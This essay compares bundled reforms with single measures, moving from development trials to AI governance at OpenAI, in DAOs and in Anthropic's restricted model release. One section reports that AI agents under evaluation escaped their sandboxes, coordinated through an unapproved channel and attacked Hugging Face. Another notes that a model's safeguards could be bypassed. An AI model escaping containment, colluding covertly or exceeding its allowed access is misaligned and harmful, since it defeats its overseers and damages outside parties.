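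The problem grows quickly with the number of agencies. Three agencies form three pairs that may have to agree, while 12 form 66. A package is justified when its components work better together, but that dependence also makes it easier for one late component to undermine the others. If each component has an independent 90 percent chance of being ready on time, three components have a 73 percent chance of all being ready, but 12 have only a 28 percent chance.

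The Bank often dealt with weak local institutions by bringing in foreign experts. Four projects in Nigeria, worth about $1.5 billion, required 722 staff-years of outside assistance. Sparks reports that this created "tremendous coordination problems" for the government and left local people with fewer chances to learn the work. The roads and other construction largely succeeded, but the Bank's auditors expected the gains in farm productivity to be very disappointing.

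When projects ran into financial or administrative trouble, managers tended to drop basic services. Kumar found that the poorest people benefited most from these services, such as clinics, housing, schools and drinking water, while better-off farmers gained most from higher production. A project meant to promote both growth and equality could therefore end up mainly promoting growth.

The components may still have belonged together. Kumar distinguishes an integrated strategy from a single integrated project. A government could plan a road, a clinic and a credit scheme for the same district and let a different agency manage each one. A UK government evaluation also concluded that related components did not need to be managed together or even belong to one project. Interviews with Bank staff suggested that a $177 million integrated project in Bangladesh would have been more effective as four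 separate ones.

Integrated projects can achieve more than their components would separately and also cost more to run, although Masset argues that these two common claims contradict each other. Suppose four unrelated projects produce benefits of 100 at a cost of 80, while one integrated project produces 115 at a cost of 100. The integrated project has larger benefits but a smaller net gain, 15 rather than 20. If separate agencies could follow a shared plan and produce the same 115 at a cost of 85, the net gain would be 30. Whether they could depends on how closely they would have to coordinate their work from day to day.

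Tendler looked for examples of good performance among 23 projects in Northeast Brazil. The more successful ones usually became much narrower than their designers had intended. Managers concentrated on one or two components, such as drinking water or land distribution, sometimes because a state governor wanted to be known for them. Late funding disrupted budgets so much that managers were free to neglect the other components. Coordinating offices also got better results when they took over a task themselves or could force another agency to do it.

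These examples support narrower projects, but managers may have chosen the components that were easiest to deliver. Installing a village water supply is simpler than persuading thousands of farmers to change how they work. Tendler also found that the same agency performed well at some times and not at others, depending on outside pressure, incentives and local interest as well as the difficulty of the task. She did not try to judge integrated development as a whole.

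### Other reasons the projects struggled

Projects that did not target poverty are the closest we have to a comparison group, but they differed from integrated projects in more than their number of components. Integrated projects often went to remote, poor regions with weak institutions, where a simple project might also have failed. Many governments kept food prices low and currencies overvalued, which made farming less profitable whatever the project did. Balacs, in *Rural Development in Africa*, concluded that local conditions, "not project mix", were probably the main influence on performance in sub-Saharan Africa, but still recommended less ambitious projects.

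Some mistakes had little to do with integration. In South Yemen, farmers resisted a high-yield wheat because their traditional variety also gave them straw for making bricks. The Bank rewarded its staff for starting new projects, and it admitted in its review that available money had often driven its lending more than demand had. A rushed project with only one component could have overlooked local needs in the same way.

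The evidence that these projects failed is also weaker than their reputation suggests. Masset found that evaluators had never collected data from comparable areas without a project. They estimated returns before a project began and sometimes revised the estimates afterwards with whatever information they had. Without such data, they couldn't tell a project that achieved nothing from one that prevented a decline.

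Production rose in most of the 11 projects that Kumar reviewed, and projects in Asia and South America performed better than those in Africa. The Asian Development Bank's *Agriculture Area Development* judged a later project a success and credited stable staff, good oversight and early attention to procedures. The bank was evaluating its own project, but its explanation suggests that competent management can make a package of measures workable.

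### What case histories can show

The best-known reforms are a poor sample for estimating how often packages fail. People study the Baruch Plan because so much was at stake and because it failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* examined why the plan had failed, to help American officials prepare for later arms talks. Russia's privatisation and the Clean Development Mechanism also became famous partly through their troubles. Tendler notes that evaluations of rural development, too, had explained failures better than successes.

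Such selection can make failure look much more common than it is. Suppose governments adopt 100 packages and 30 fail. If historians write about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they will describe 15 failures and 7 successes. A reader who counted these cases would put the failure rate at 68 percent instead of 30.

Even a complete list of reforms could be misleading, because governments are more likely to try a package when a problem is hard. In the invented example below, packages and single measures each solve 70 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones.

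| Reforms | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 packages | 14 of 20 solved | 24 of 80 solved | 38% |
| 100 single measures | 56 of 80 solved | 6 of 20 solved | 62% |

Packages look much worse overall only because governments used them on harder problems. The Bank's comparison may be biased in the same way, since its rural projects had harder goals and were often in more difficult locations.

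There is no known failure rate from a representative sample of bundled reforms. Donaldson's figure covers a large set of projects, not just famous ones, but it mixes packages with simpler projects and leaves out any that were never completed. Most of the projects it covers were satisfactory, so it doesn't support the idea that ambitious reforms nearly always fail.

Case histories are more useful for finding out how a package can go wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying the decisions within an episode instead of relying on its outcome. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* objected that the Americans could go on making bombs through most of Baruch's process, which is direct evidence that the order of steps mattered to the Soviets. It doesn't show whether they would have agreed to a different order. We also can't know whether the Bank's staff were right about the Bangladesh project, because nobody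 ran the four separate projects in a similar district for comparison.

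## Field trials of single tools and of packages

A randomised trial provides the comparison group that the World Bank's rural projects lacked. Researchers choose by lottery which people or villages receive a programme. The groups therefore differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the programme. Economists have run such trials on microcredit, a single tool with several goals, and on the "graduation" programme, a package for very poor households.

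### Microcredit

Microcredit means small loans to people ordinary banks turn away, often women with tiny businesses such as market stalls. Its supporters expected it to end poverty, give women more power in their households and pay for itself through interest, so it could grow without donors.

*Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) summarises six studies from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. In Bosnia, a lender offered loans to a random half of about 1,200 applicants it would normally have rejected. In the other five countries, researchers chose at random which neighbourhoods or villages would get access to loans, and later compared households there with households in the areas not chosen.

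The results on poverty were disappointing. Some borrowers expanded their businesses, but none of the six studies found a clear rise in average household income, and there was little sign that families consumed more overall. Of the four studies that measured women's influence at home, three found no effect and the Mexican study found a small increase.

The trials did not test whether microcredit pays for itself, but lenders' accounts suggest that it often comes close. *The Microfinance Business Model* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2018) studied 1,335 lenders. The median lender's subsidy was $26 per borrower, though heavily subsidised lenders pulled the average up to $132. Microcredit may have done best on this goal because a lender will eventually close if its customers don't repay, but can survive if their incomes stay the same.

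Some borrowers could have gained more than the averages suggest, because most households that could get a loan did not take one. In Hyderabad, India, about 27 percent of households had a microcredit loan in the neighbourhoods the lender entered first, compared with 18 percent in the others, where rival lenders were active. If each additional borrower had gained $100, the average difference would have been only $9 per household, which could easily go undetected in a survey.

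Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman call the effects "modestly positive, but not transformative". They also found little evidence of the widespread harm that critics had feared. The trials therefore count against the claim that microcredit is enough to end poverty, but not against the claim that it helps some people.

### The graduation programme

BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, designed the graduation programme for people whom loans and training had not helped. It assumes that very poor families face several obstacles at once, as supporters of integrated rural development did, but it works with individual households and lasts about two years. Each household receives:

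- an asset that can earn money, usually livestock, which it chooses from a list
- training in how to look after the asset
- food or cash for a few months, so that the family doesn't have to sell or eat the animals
- regular coaching visits
- help with saving
- in most countries, health education or services.

In *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (2015), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested the programme on 10,495 households in six countries. Villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, field staff checked the poorest, and a lottery decided which of those households could take part. Researchers surveyed everyone when the programme ended and again a year later.

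At the end of the programme, participating households were doing better than the comparison group on all ten of the study's main measures. Their consumption was $4.55 per person per month higher, a difference of about 5 percent. (Dollar figures here and in the table are adjusted for differences in local prices.) A year later, the gains in consumption, food security and assets had hardly changed, while those in income and mental health had shrunk but were still clear. Women's say in household decisions had risen by only 0.05 standard deviations by the end of the programme, and a year later the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The package therefore had lasting economic effects but did little better than microcredit at empowering women.

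The programme cost about as much as a household normally consumed in a year. The table compares its cost with the extra consumption it produced. The last two columns use different discount rates, which set how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed.

| Country | Households in the trial | Cost per household | Benefit per $1 (5% discount rate) | Benefit per $1 (10% discount rate) |
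|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 925 | $4,157 | $2.60 | $1.24 |
| Ghana | 2,606 | $5,408 | $1.33 | $0.63 |
| Honduras | 2,403 | $3,090 | −$1.98 | −$0.84 |
| India | 978 | $1,455 | $4.33 | $2.11 |
| Pakistan | 1,299 | $5,962 | $1.79 | $0.88 |
| Peru | 2,284 | $5,742 | $1.46 | $0.69 |

At the lower rate, the programme was worth its cost in five of the six countries, assuming the third-year gains last for ever. In those five countries, 84 to 88 percent of the estimated benefits come from the fourth year onwards, which nobody had yet observed. The programme would still cover its cost if the gains faded by up to 1.8 percent a year in Ghana and 31 percent a year in India. Later evidence makes lasting gains more plausible. *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor* (Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the gains in India and Bangladesh were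 still growing after seven years.

In Honduras most households received chickens, and many of the chickens died of disease. By the final survey, households in the programme owned less than the comparison group. If the deaths explain this, training, coaching and savings accounts could not make up for the lost chickens.

The trial tested whether the whole package was sufficient, not whether every part was necessary. A charity could not learn from it whether dropping the coaching visits to reach twice as many families would work.

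### How a factorial trial separates the parts

To find out what each part of a package contributes, researchers need groups that receive different combinations. In a full factorial trial, they test every combination. With two measures there are four groups, which receive neither measure, only the first, only the second, or both. Researchers can then calculate the interaction between the measures:

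interaction = both − only the first − only the second + neither

Each term is the average result in one group. A positive interaction means the measures are complements. If any of the four groups is missing, researchers can't calculate the interaction without assuming what that group's average result would have been.

One of the six microcredit studies came from such a trial. Areas of Ethiopia received loans, a family planning programme, both or neither. The researchers found no increase in contraceptive use from either programme or from both together, though supporters of linking the two had hoped the combination would do more.

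Factorial trials need many participants to detect interactions between measures. An interaction is calculated from four averages, each with its own random error, so estimating it as precisely as the average effect of one measure takes four times as many households. If the interaction is half as large as that effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many. This helps to explain why supporters of packages often claim that the parts reinforce each other but seldom have evidence.

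### Taking the package apart in Ghana

The Ghanaian part of the six-country trial included extra groups that received only one component. According to J-PAL's *Graduating the Ultra-Poor in Ghana*, a summary by a network of poverty researchers, 666 households were offered the graduation programme, 733 were offered only a savings account with weekly collection of deposits, and 164 received only an asset (four goats).

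Giving households only goats produced no lasting improvement. After two and three years, these households owned more goats than the comparison group but fewer than households in the full programme, and they had kept fewer of their other animals. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training and cash support helped families in the full programme keep their livestock and take more risks in business. However, the goats-only group was small, and the researchers had not surveyed it before the trial.

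Savings accounts alone had better results. In the published version of the study, Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues (2022) conclude that their effects were similar to the full programme's but did not last. Adding a 50 percent bonus to whatever people saved raised weekly deposits by only 9 percent, whereas deposits in the full programme were more than twice as high as with the account alone.

Half of the households in the graduation programme also received a savings account. These two groups, the accounts-only group and the comparison group formed a small factorial trial. The account and the rest of the programme together raised savings by $12.90 more than the sum of their separate effects, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance, so they were complements for saving. But households in the programme earned more from their businesses after three years whether or not they had an account,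 so the account was apparently not necessary for that goal.

The trial showed that goats alone were not enough. It could not separate the effects of training, coaching and cash support, because households received all three or none.

### Removing one part at a time in Niger

In Niger the government ran a similar programme for women who were already receiving monthly cash payments. Bossuroy, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling psychosocial and capital constraints to alleviate poverty*, randomly divided 322 villages, with 4,712 participating households, into four groups. One group continued with the monthly payments alone. The other three also received a core package of coaching, savings groups and business training. Of these three, one also received a single cash grant, another received psychosocial support, and the third received both. The psychosocial support consisted of a week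 of life-skills training and a film about a couple who overcome hardship, followed by a village discussion.

| Added to the core components | Cost per household | Gain in consumption after 6 months | Gain in consumption after 18 months | Gain in community closeness after 18 months | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | $482 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | $0.80 |
| Psychosocial support | $263 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | $1.71 |
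| Both | $584 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.10 | $1.28 |

The gains are in standard deviations. The full package raised consumption most, but the version without the grant produced the most benefit per dollar, although its advantage over the full package could be due to chance. A funder who wanted the largest gain per family might choose the full package, while a government with a fixed budget might reach more people with the version without the grant. After six months, the version with only the cash grant had looked better than the version with only psychosocial support, so a government that evaluated them then could have dropped the more cost-effective component.

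Adding the grant to psychosocial support also halved the gain in community closeness. Bossuroy and colleagues found signs that cash grants slightly strained relationships, for instance by making women feel more different from their neighbours. The package succeeded despite this small conflict between its goals, which a trial of the full package alone would have missed.

Dean Karlan, one of the researchers, said in a Northwestern University article (2022) that fighting poverty is "about working on multiple fronts". The trial supports this only to the extent that all three combinations worked. It does not show that they worked better than their parts would have separately, because no group received only the core components. Bossuroy and colleagues acknowledge that this also prevents a simple measure of whether the cash grant and the psychosocial support complemented each other.

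Results from the missing group, which would have received only the core components, could change the answer. Suppose the core components alone would have raised consumption by c. After 18 months, the grant added 0.07 (0.25 − 0.18) for women who also had psychosocial support, and would have added 0.12 − c for women who did not. The grant and the support are complements if c is more than 0.05. If c is less than 0.05, each adds less to consumption when the other is present.

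### How many changes to ask for

A package can also fail because it asks people to do too much. Wilson, Senay and colleagues, in *When it Comes to Lifestyle Recommendations, More is Sometimes Less*, combined 150 research reports on programmes that encouraged people to eat better, exercise or stop smoking. They expected a few recommendations to hold people's interest and a long list to exhaust their self-control. The average improvements, again in standard deviations, fit that prediction:

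| Number of recommendations | Groups studied | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 0.10 |
| One | 15 | 0.17 |
| Two or three | 110 | 0.33 |
| Four or more | 106 | 0.19 |

Programmes of average or above-average length did best with two or three recommendations, while the shortest did best with one, though the estimate for short programmes with a single recommendation was very imprecise. The drop after three recommendations was larger when community volunteers ran the programme than when health professionals did.

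In most of the studies, researchers randomly assigned people to a programme or a comparison group, but nobody randomised the number of recommendations in a programme. Programmes with four or more may have differed in other ways, such as the health of the people they recruited. Wilson and colleagues adjusted for length and several other differences, but could not rule out others. Only 15 groups received a single recommendation, so the comparison between one and several is weaker than the size of the review suggests.

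In five of those 15 groups, researchers also measured behaviours that the programme did not mention, which provides a small test of whether a single tool serves other goals. The targeted behaviour improved by 0.33 standard deviations and the others by 0.04. People advised to exercise more, for example, could not be relied on to start eating better as well.

### What does not carry over to AI governance

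The trials show that a package can outperform its parts, and that some packages include unnecessary parts. We cannot use them to estimate how often packages would succeed in AI policy, partly because the goals of these programmes rarely conflicted. A family that earns more, for example, can usually also eat better and save more. Trials of livestock and training cannot show whether a package would resolve a conflict like the one between dispersing power and preventing misuse.

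Governments and charities could also repeat the programmes with changes. After the chickens died in Honduras, for example, a charity could offer goats in the next village. But a country that lost control of a superintelligent system might not be able to try a different safety rule.

Researchers could see most of the results within three years. The effects of an AI policy on income might appear that quickly, but a flaw in alignment could stay hidden until systems were capable enough to act on it. A concentration of power might also take longer than a trial to become entrenched.

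Finally, a trial needs a comparison group that the programme does not affect. In three of the six countries, Banerjee and colleagues checked whether the graduation programme affected neighbours who were left out, and found no substantial effect. Published model weights would be available to everyone, including people in any comparison country.

Some parts of an AI package could still be tested in trials. A government could use a lottery to decide which towns received an AI dividend first, then measure incomes, savings and voting. This would give good evidence about the dividend, but not about whether the commissioners of the fund that paid it would stop a dangerous project.

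## What AI organisations and model releases have shown

We can't learn from a trial whether the people in charge of a powerful AI project would stop it when stopping was expensive, but a few organisations have faced similar decisions and left a public record. OpenAI designed its legal structure to keep AI safe, avoid undue concentrations of power and share the benefits. Some online organisations have given a vote to everyone who holds their digital tokens. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of its hacking ability.

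### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI thought safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI, which would take billions of dollars.

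To raise the money, the nonprofit created a company in 2019 that could take investment. OpenAI (2019) described its main protections:

- **Control:** The nonprofit's board governed the company, and the mission came before investors' returns.
- **Conflicts of interest:** Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.
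- **Profits:** The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.

Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the investment earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. However, the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change.

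The caps left part of the distribution problem open. Another forum post, *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, points out that OpenAI had not said how it would distribute the profits above the cap. The structure also did little to disperse power. It kept investors from taking control but gave the final say to a small board that the public could not vote out.

### The board crisis of November 2023

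OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors' legal right to dismiss Altman was not enough to give them control of the company, because they could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the company would have been worth little to the nonprofit, and Microsoft would have had both the staff and a licence to much of the technology.

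This was an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. The directors explained very little and did not say they were trying to prevent the release of an unsafe model. A board with a clearer reason might have kept the support of more staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares soon at a high price.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would become a separate charity for health care, education and science, and the business would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that the board of such a company decides how to weigh these interests. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's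 Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reportedly demand their money back, up to $26.6 billion plus interest, if the company did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, pressed for changes. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In October 2025 the two offices agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners, compares the result with the earlier structure:

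| Goal | Protection from 2019 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The mission came before profit in every decision | Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security, but may weigh profit on other matters |
| Safety | The nonprofit's board ran the company | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release |
| Safety | OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project near AGI | The pledge is still in the Charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
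| Dispersed power | The nonprofit alone would govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence excluded it | The nonprofit has no special right over AGI, and the exclusion is gone |
| Distribution | Returns above the caps went to the nonprofit | No caps; the nonprofit owns 26 percent of the company and may receive more shares |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints directors, but other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of them in any twelve months with a two-thirds vote. Microsoft's licence changed in stages. Willison (2026) traced the wording on OpenAI's website and found that the remaining AGI clause appeared to end in April 2026.

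OpenAI presents the new structure as a better way to serve the same mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) calls it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and argues that the Foundation will have more to spend on charity as the company grows. In May 2025, Altman defended dropping the caps, saying they made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. If competition does keep profits down, however, few investors would ever reach a cap of 100 times their money, and keeping the cap would cost them little.

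The change helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and hurts it if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. Let V be the total return to all owners and C the most that investors and employees could receive under the caps. The nonprofit would have received roughly V − C under the old rules, once V was above C, and it gets 0.26V under the new ones. The old rules were better for it when:

V > C/0.74, or about 1.35C

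Suppose C was $2 trillion, an invented figure because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. With a total return of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old rules and would get $260 billion under the new ones. With a return of $10 trillion, it would have received $8 trillion and would now get $2.6 trillion. It would also get extra shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many. The caps mattered most if AGI made its owners extremely rich, which is the case OpenAI designed them for.

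Not For Private Gain calls the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the December 2024 proposal. Its main safety concern is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. It also warns that the promise of extra shares could make the Foundation favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The commissioners of the Sanders wealth fund would face a similar temptation.

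### OpenAI's new structure in practice

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can delay a release, but weaker evidence that it could impose a long and expensive delay, since OpenAI has not published details of either case.

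In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible for the attack until a week after it had ended.

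These were safety and security decisions, so the new rules required directors to consider only the mission. But the directors could not weigh a risk that nobody had told them about, and it is not known whether the committee had heard of the earlier escapes. The agents also did the damage during testing, when there was not yet a release to halt. The Foundation apparently had no staff of its own to oversee the company, only part-time directors. OpenAI later slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards. Not For Private Gain rated three of the commitments it reviewed as potentially broken: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors.

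In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board and safety committee. He does not vote on the company's board, so his appointment met the states' requirement for a second Foundation director without a seat on that board. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, and calls the appointment the bare minimum. That seems a little harsh, because someone with Christiano's expertise may be more useful on a safety committee than several directors who merely have no conflict of interest.

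Critics also point to what OpenAI now leaves out of its statements. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 filings referred to building safe AI and spreading the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, whereas its current mission does not explicitly mention safety. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says OpenAI expects to sometimes work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems, but he does not repeat the pledge to stop competing, which remains in OpenAI's Charter.

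OpenAI now puts more weight on a different way of dispersing power. Altman and Pachocki (2026) argue in *Built for broad benefit* that a future with widely distributed power is safer, and they want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". This would spread access without giving users any say over the company, which could still change the model, raise the price or cut them off.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held this much at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million during the year. It received its new stake only in October, so comparing its giving with its wealth is unfair for 2025. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1 percent of its wealth, while US private foundations generally have to spend about 5 percent. Nearly all of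 that wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, a coalition of critics urges the Foundation to diversify in case AI companies lose value.

The courts have not settled whether OpenAI broke its original promises. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued over the move away from nonprofit control, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust (Michigan Public, 2026).

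OpenAI is one company, and nobody knows what it would have done as an ordinary business. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares it with Google, a conventional corporation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a separate trust. She concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" because they need so much capital. OpenAI has clearly faced this pressure, but "any" is too strong. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models, and Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld one, although these decisions may have cost the companies little in the long run.

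OpenAI's investors wanted the caps on their returns and the nonprofit's full control removed, and OpenAI could renegotiate both. Most of the protections that survived were ones that two public officials insisted on. This is a reason to give someone outside an organisation the power to enforce its promises, though the officials still had to compromise.

### Who votes in token-governed organisations

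A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, has no board that investors could pressure. People who hold its digital tokens vote on proposals, usually with one vote per token, and software on a blockchain can carry out the result. Goertzel's proposed AI network would weight votes by reputation to try to avoid rule by the rich. Most existing DAOs do not weight votes this way, so they provide some evidence about the problem he wants to solve.

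Voting power in the largest DAOs is highly concentrated. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, examined ten of them in *Dissecting the DAO* (2022) and found that fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues also found high concentration across 21 DAOs.

*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) examines the lending service Compound, the currency exchange Uniswap and the naming service ENS. A small number of addresses held most of the voting power in each, but the large holders rarely overturned what smaller voters wanted. They may have mostly agreed with everyone else. They may also have influenced which proposals reached a vote, and a count of votes would miss that influence.

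The figures measure blockchain addresses, not people. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. A rich investor can also divide tokens among many addresses and appear to be many people. Many DAOs let holders assign their votes to a delegate, whose power is less secure than that of an owner with the same share of votes because the holders can take their votes back.

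Low turnout lets a minority win. In July 2024 a group of investors proposed that Compound put 499,000 of its tokens, then worth about $24 million, into a fund the group had created. The proposal passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. Compound has 10 million tokens, so only 13 percent were used to vote, and less than 7 percent were enough to win. The group agreed to drop the plan after an outcry. Turnout in one bitterly contested vote may not be typical, but this case shows that a determined group can win with few votes when most holders stay away.

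For decentralised AI, the closest comparison is Bittensor, a network that pays people in tokens for AI services. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed the network's 64 active subnetworks and found that both rewards and stake, the tokens participants commit to the network, were considerably concentrated. Rewards depended far more on stake than on the quality of the work. This suggests that an AI network can have the same problem as a financial one. But stake and rewards are not votes on the network's rules, and comparable figures on turnout in AI networks are hard to find.

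The studies cover at most a few dozen networks, with some overlap, and researchers chose mainly large ones that manage financial services. They are strong evidence that handing out tradable votes does not by itself disperse power. People can sell their votes or ignore them, much as many Russians sold their vouchers. The studies don't show how well reputation-weighted voting or one vote per person would work. One vote per person would also need a reliable way to stop people from registering twice.

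### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to selected organisations that run important software and infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The early access was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool, which is the idea behind an "adaptation buffer".

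The danger was real, although its size is uncertain. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a large jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less evidence of a practical improvement in finding them.

The main complaint was that Anthropic alone had decided who could defend themselves with its best model. A bank in the programme could use it to search its own software for flaws, while a small business or a foreign hospital had to wait. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access leaves control with a few companies and US agencies, and that too little attention goes to improving defences. Flaws still have to be patched after they are found, and the systems for patching software were already struggling to keep up.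 The Trump administration had meanwhile proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. It objects to making restriction the long-term plan, partly because one researcher estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only about six to nine months. If that is correct, Anthropic could delay wide access to these abilities but not prevent it.

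On 9 June Anthropic released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5, which was the same underlying model with added safeguards. When a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a strong model's answers to train a smaller one), an older and weaker model answered it instead.

Most people could now use the model for most purposes, and the restriction applied to a few abilities instead of the whole system. But blocking distillation also restricts a company's competitors, and Anthropic at first did this without telling users. Researchers complained that Anthropic was deliberately hampering open-source work, and within two days the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. Users could still contest the decision, at least when they knew about it.

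The general release also had a weakness that the restricted one had avoided. On 12 June, Amazon told the White House that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. The government then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In less than two weeks, the government had replaced Anthropic in making the most important decision about access.

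According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), anyone could use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos, the same model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields. A small security firm could now ask for access, but Anthropic still decided whether to grant it. If an independent body made that decision under published rules and heard appeals, dangerous abilities would stay restricted and Anthropic would give up some of its power over access.

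We can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, so we can't tell from this one case how many attacks the restriction prevented. Defenders could also use Mythos to repair the same flaws that attackers would exploit, so we can't assume that early access would help as much against pathogens.

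## How to take a bundled claim apart and test it

Someone judging a new proposal for governing AI will rarely have trial results or a long record to go on, but they can check the proposal's reasoning. They also need to check their own, because people are unreliable judges of things with several benefits. Experiments have found that people can overrate such things, by assuming a technology is safe because it is useful, or underrate them, by assuming a tool does each of its jobs badly because it has several.

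### Thinking a technology is safe because it is useful

People who consider a technology very beneficial tend to think it carries little risk. In the real world, high benefits and high risks are more likely to go together, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suggest in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people base both judgements on their overall feeling about a technology, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic.

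In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and chemical plants. A randomly chosen group of 28 had about five seconds for each rating before the computer started beeping, while the other 26 could take as long as they liked. If people fall back on feelings when they can't think carefully, the hurried students should show a stronger link between high benefit and low risk, and they did. The correlation between the two ratings was calculated across students for each item, and it averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the unhurried group. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. With so few students, the figures for single items are imprecise, but 19 of the 23 differed in the expected direction.

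In the second experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage described only risks or only benefits. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention benefits. Passages about large benefits lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies.

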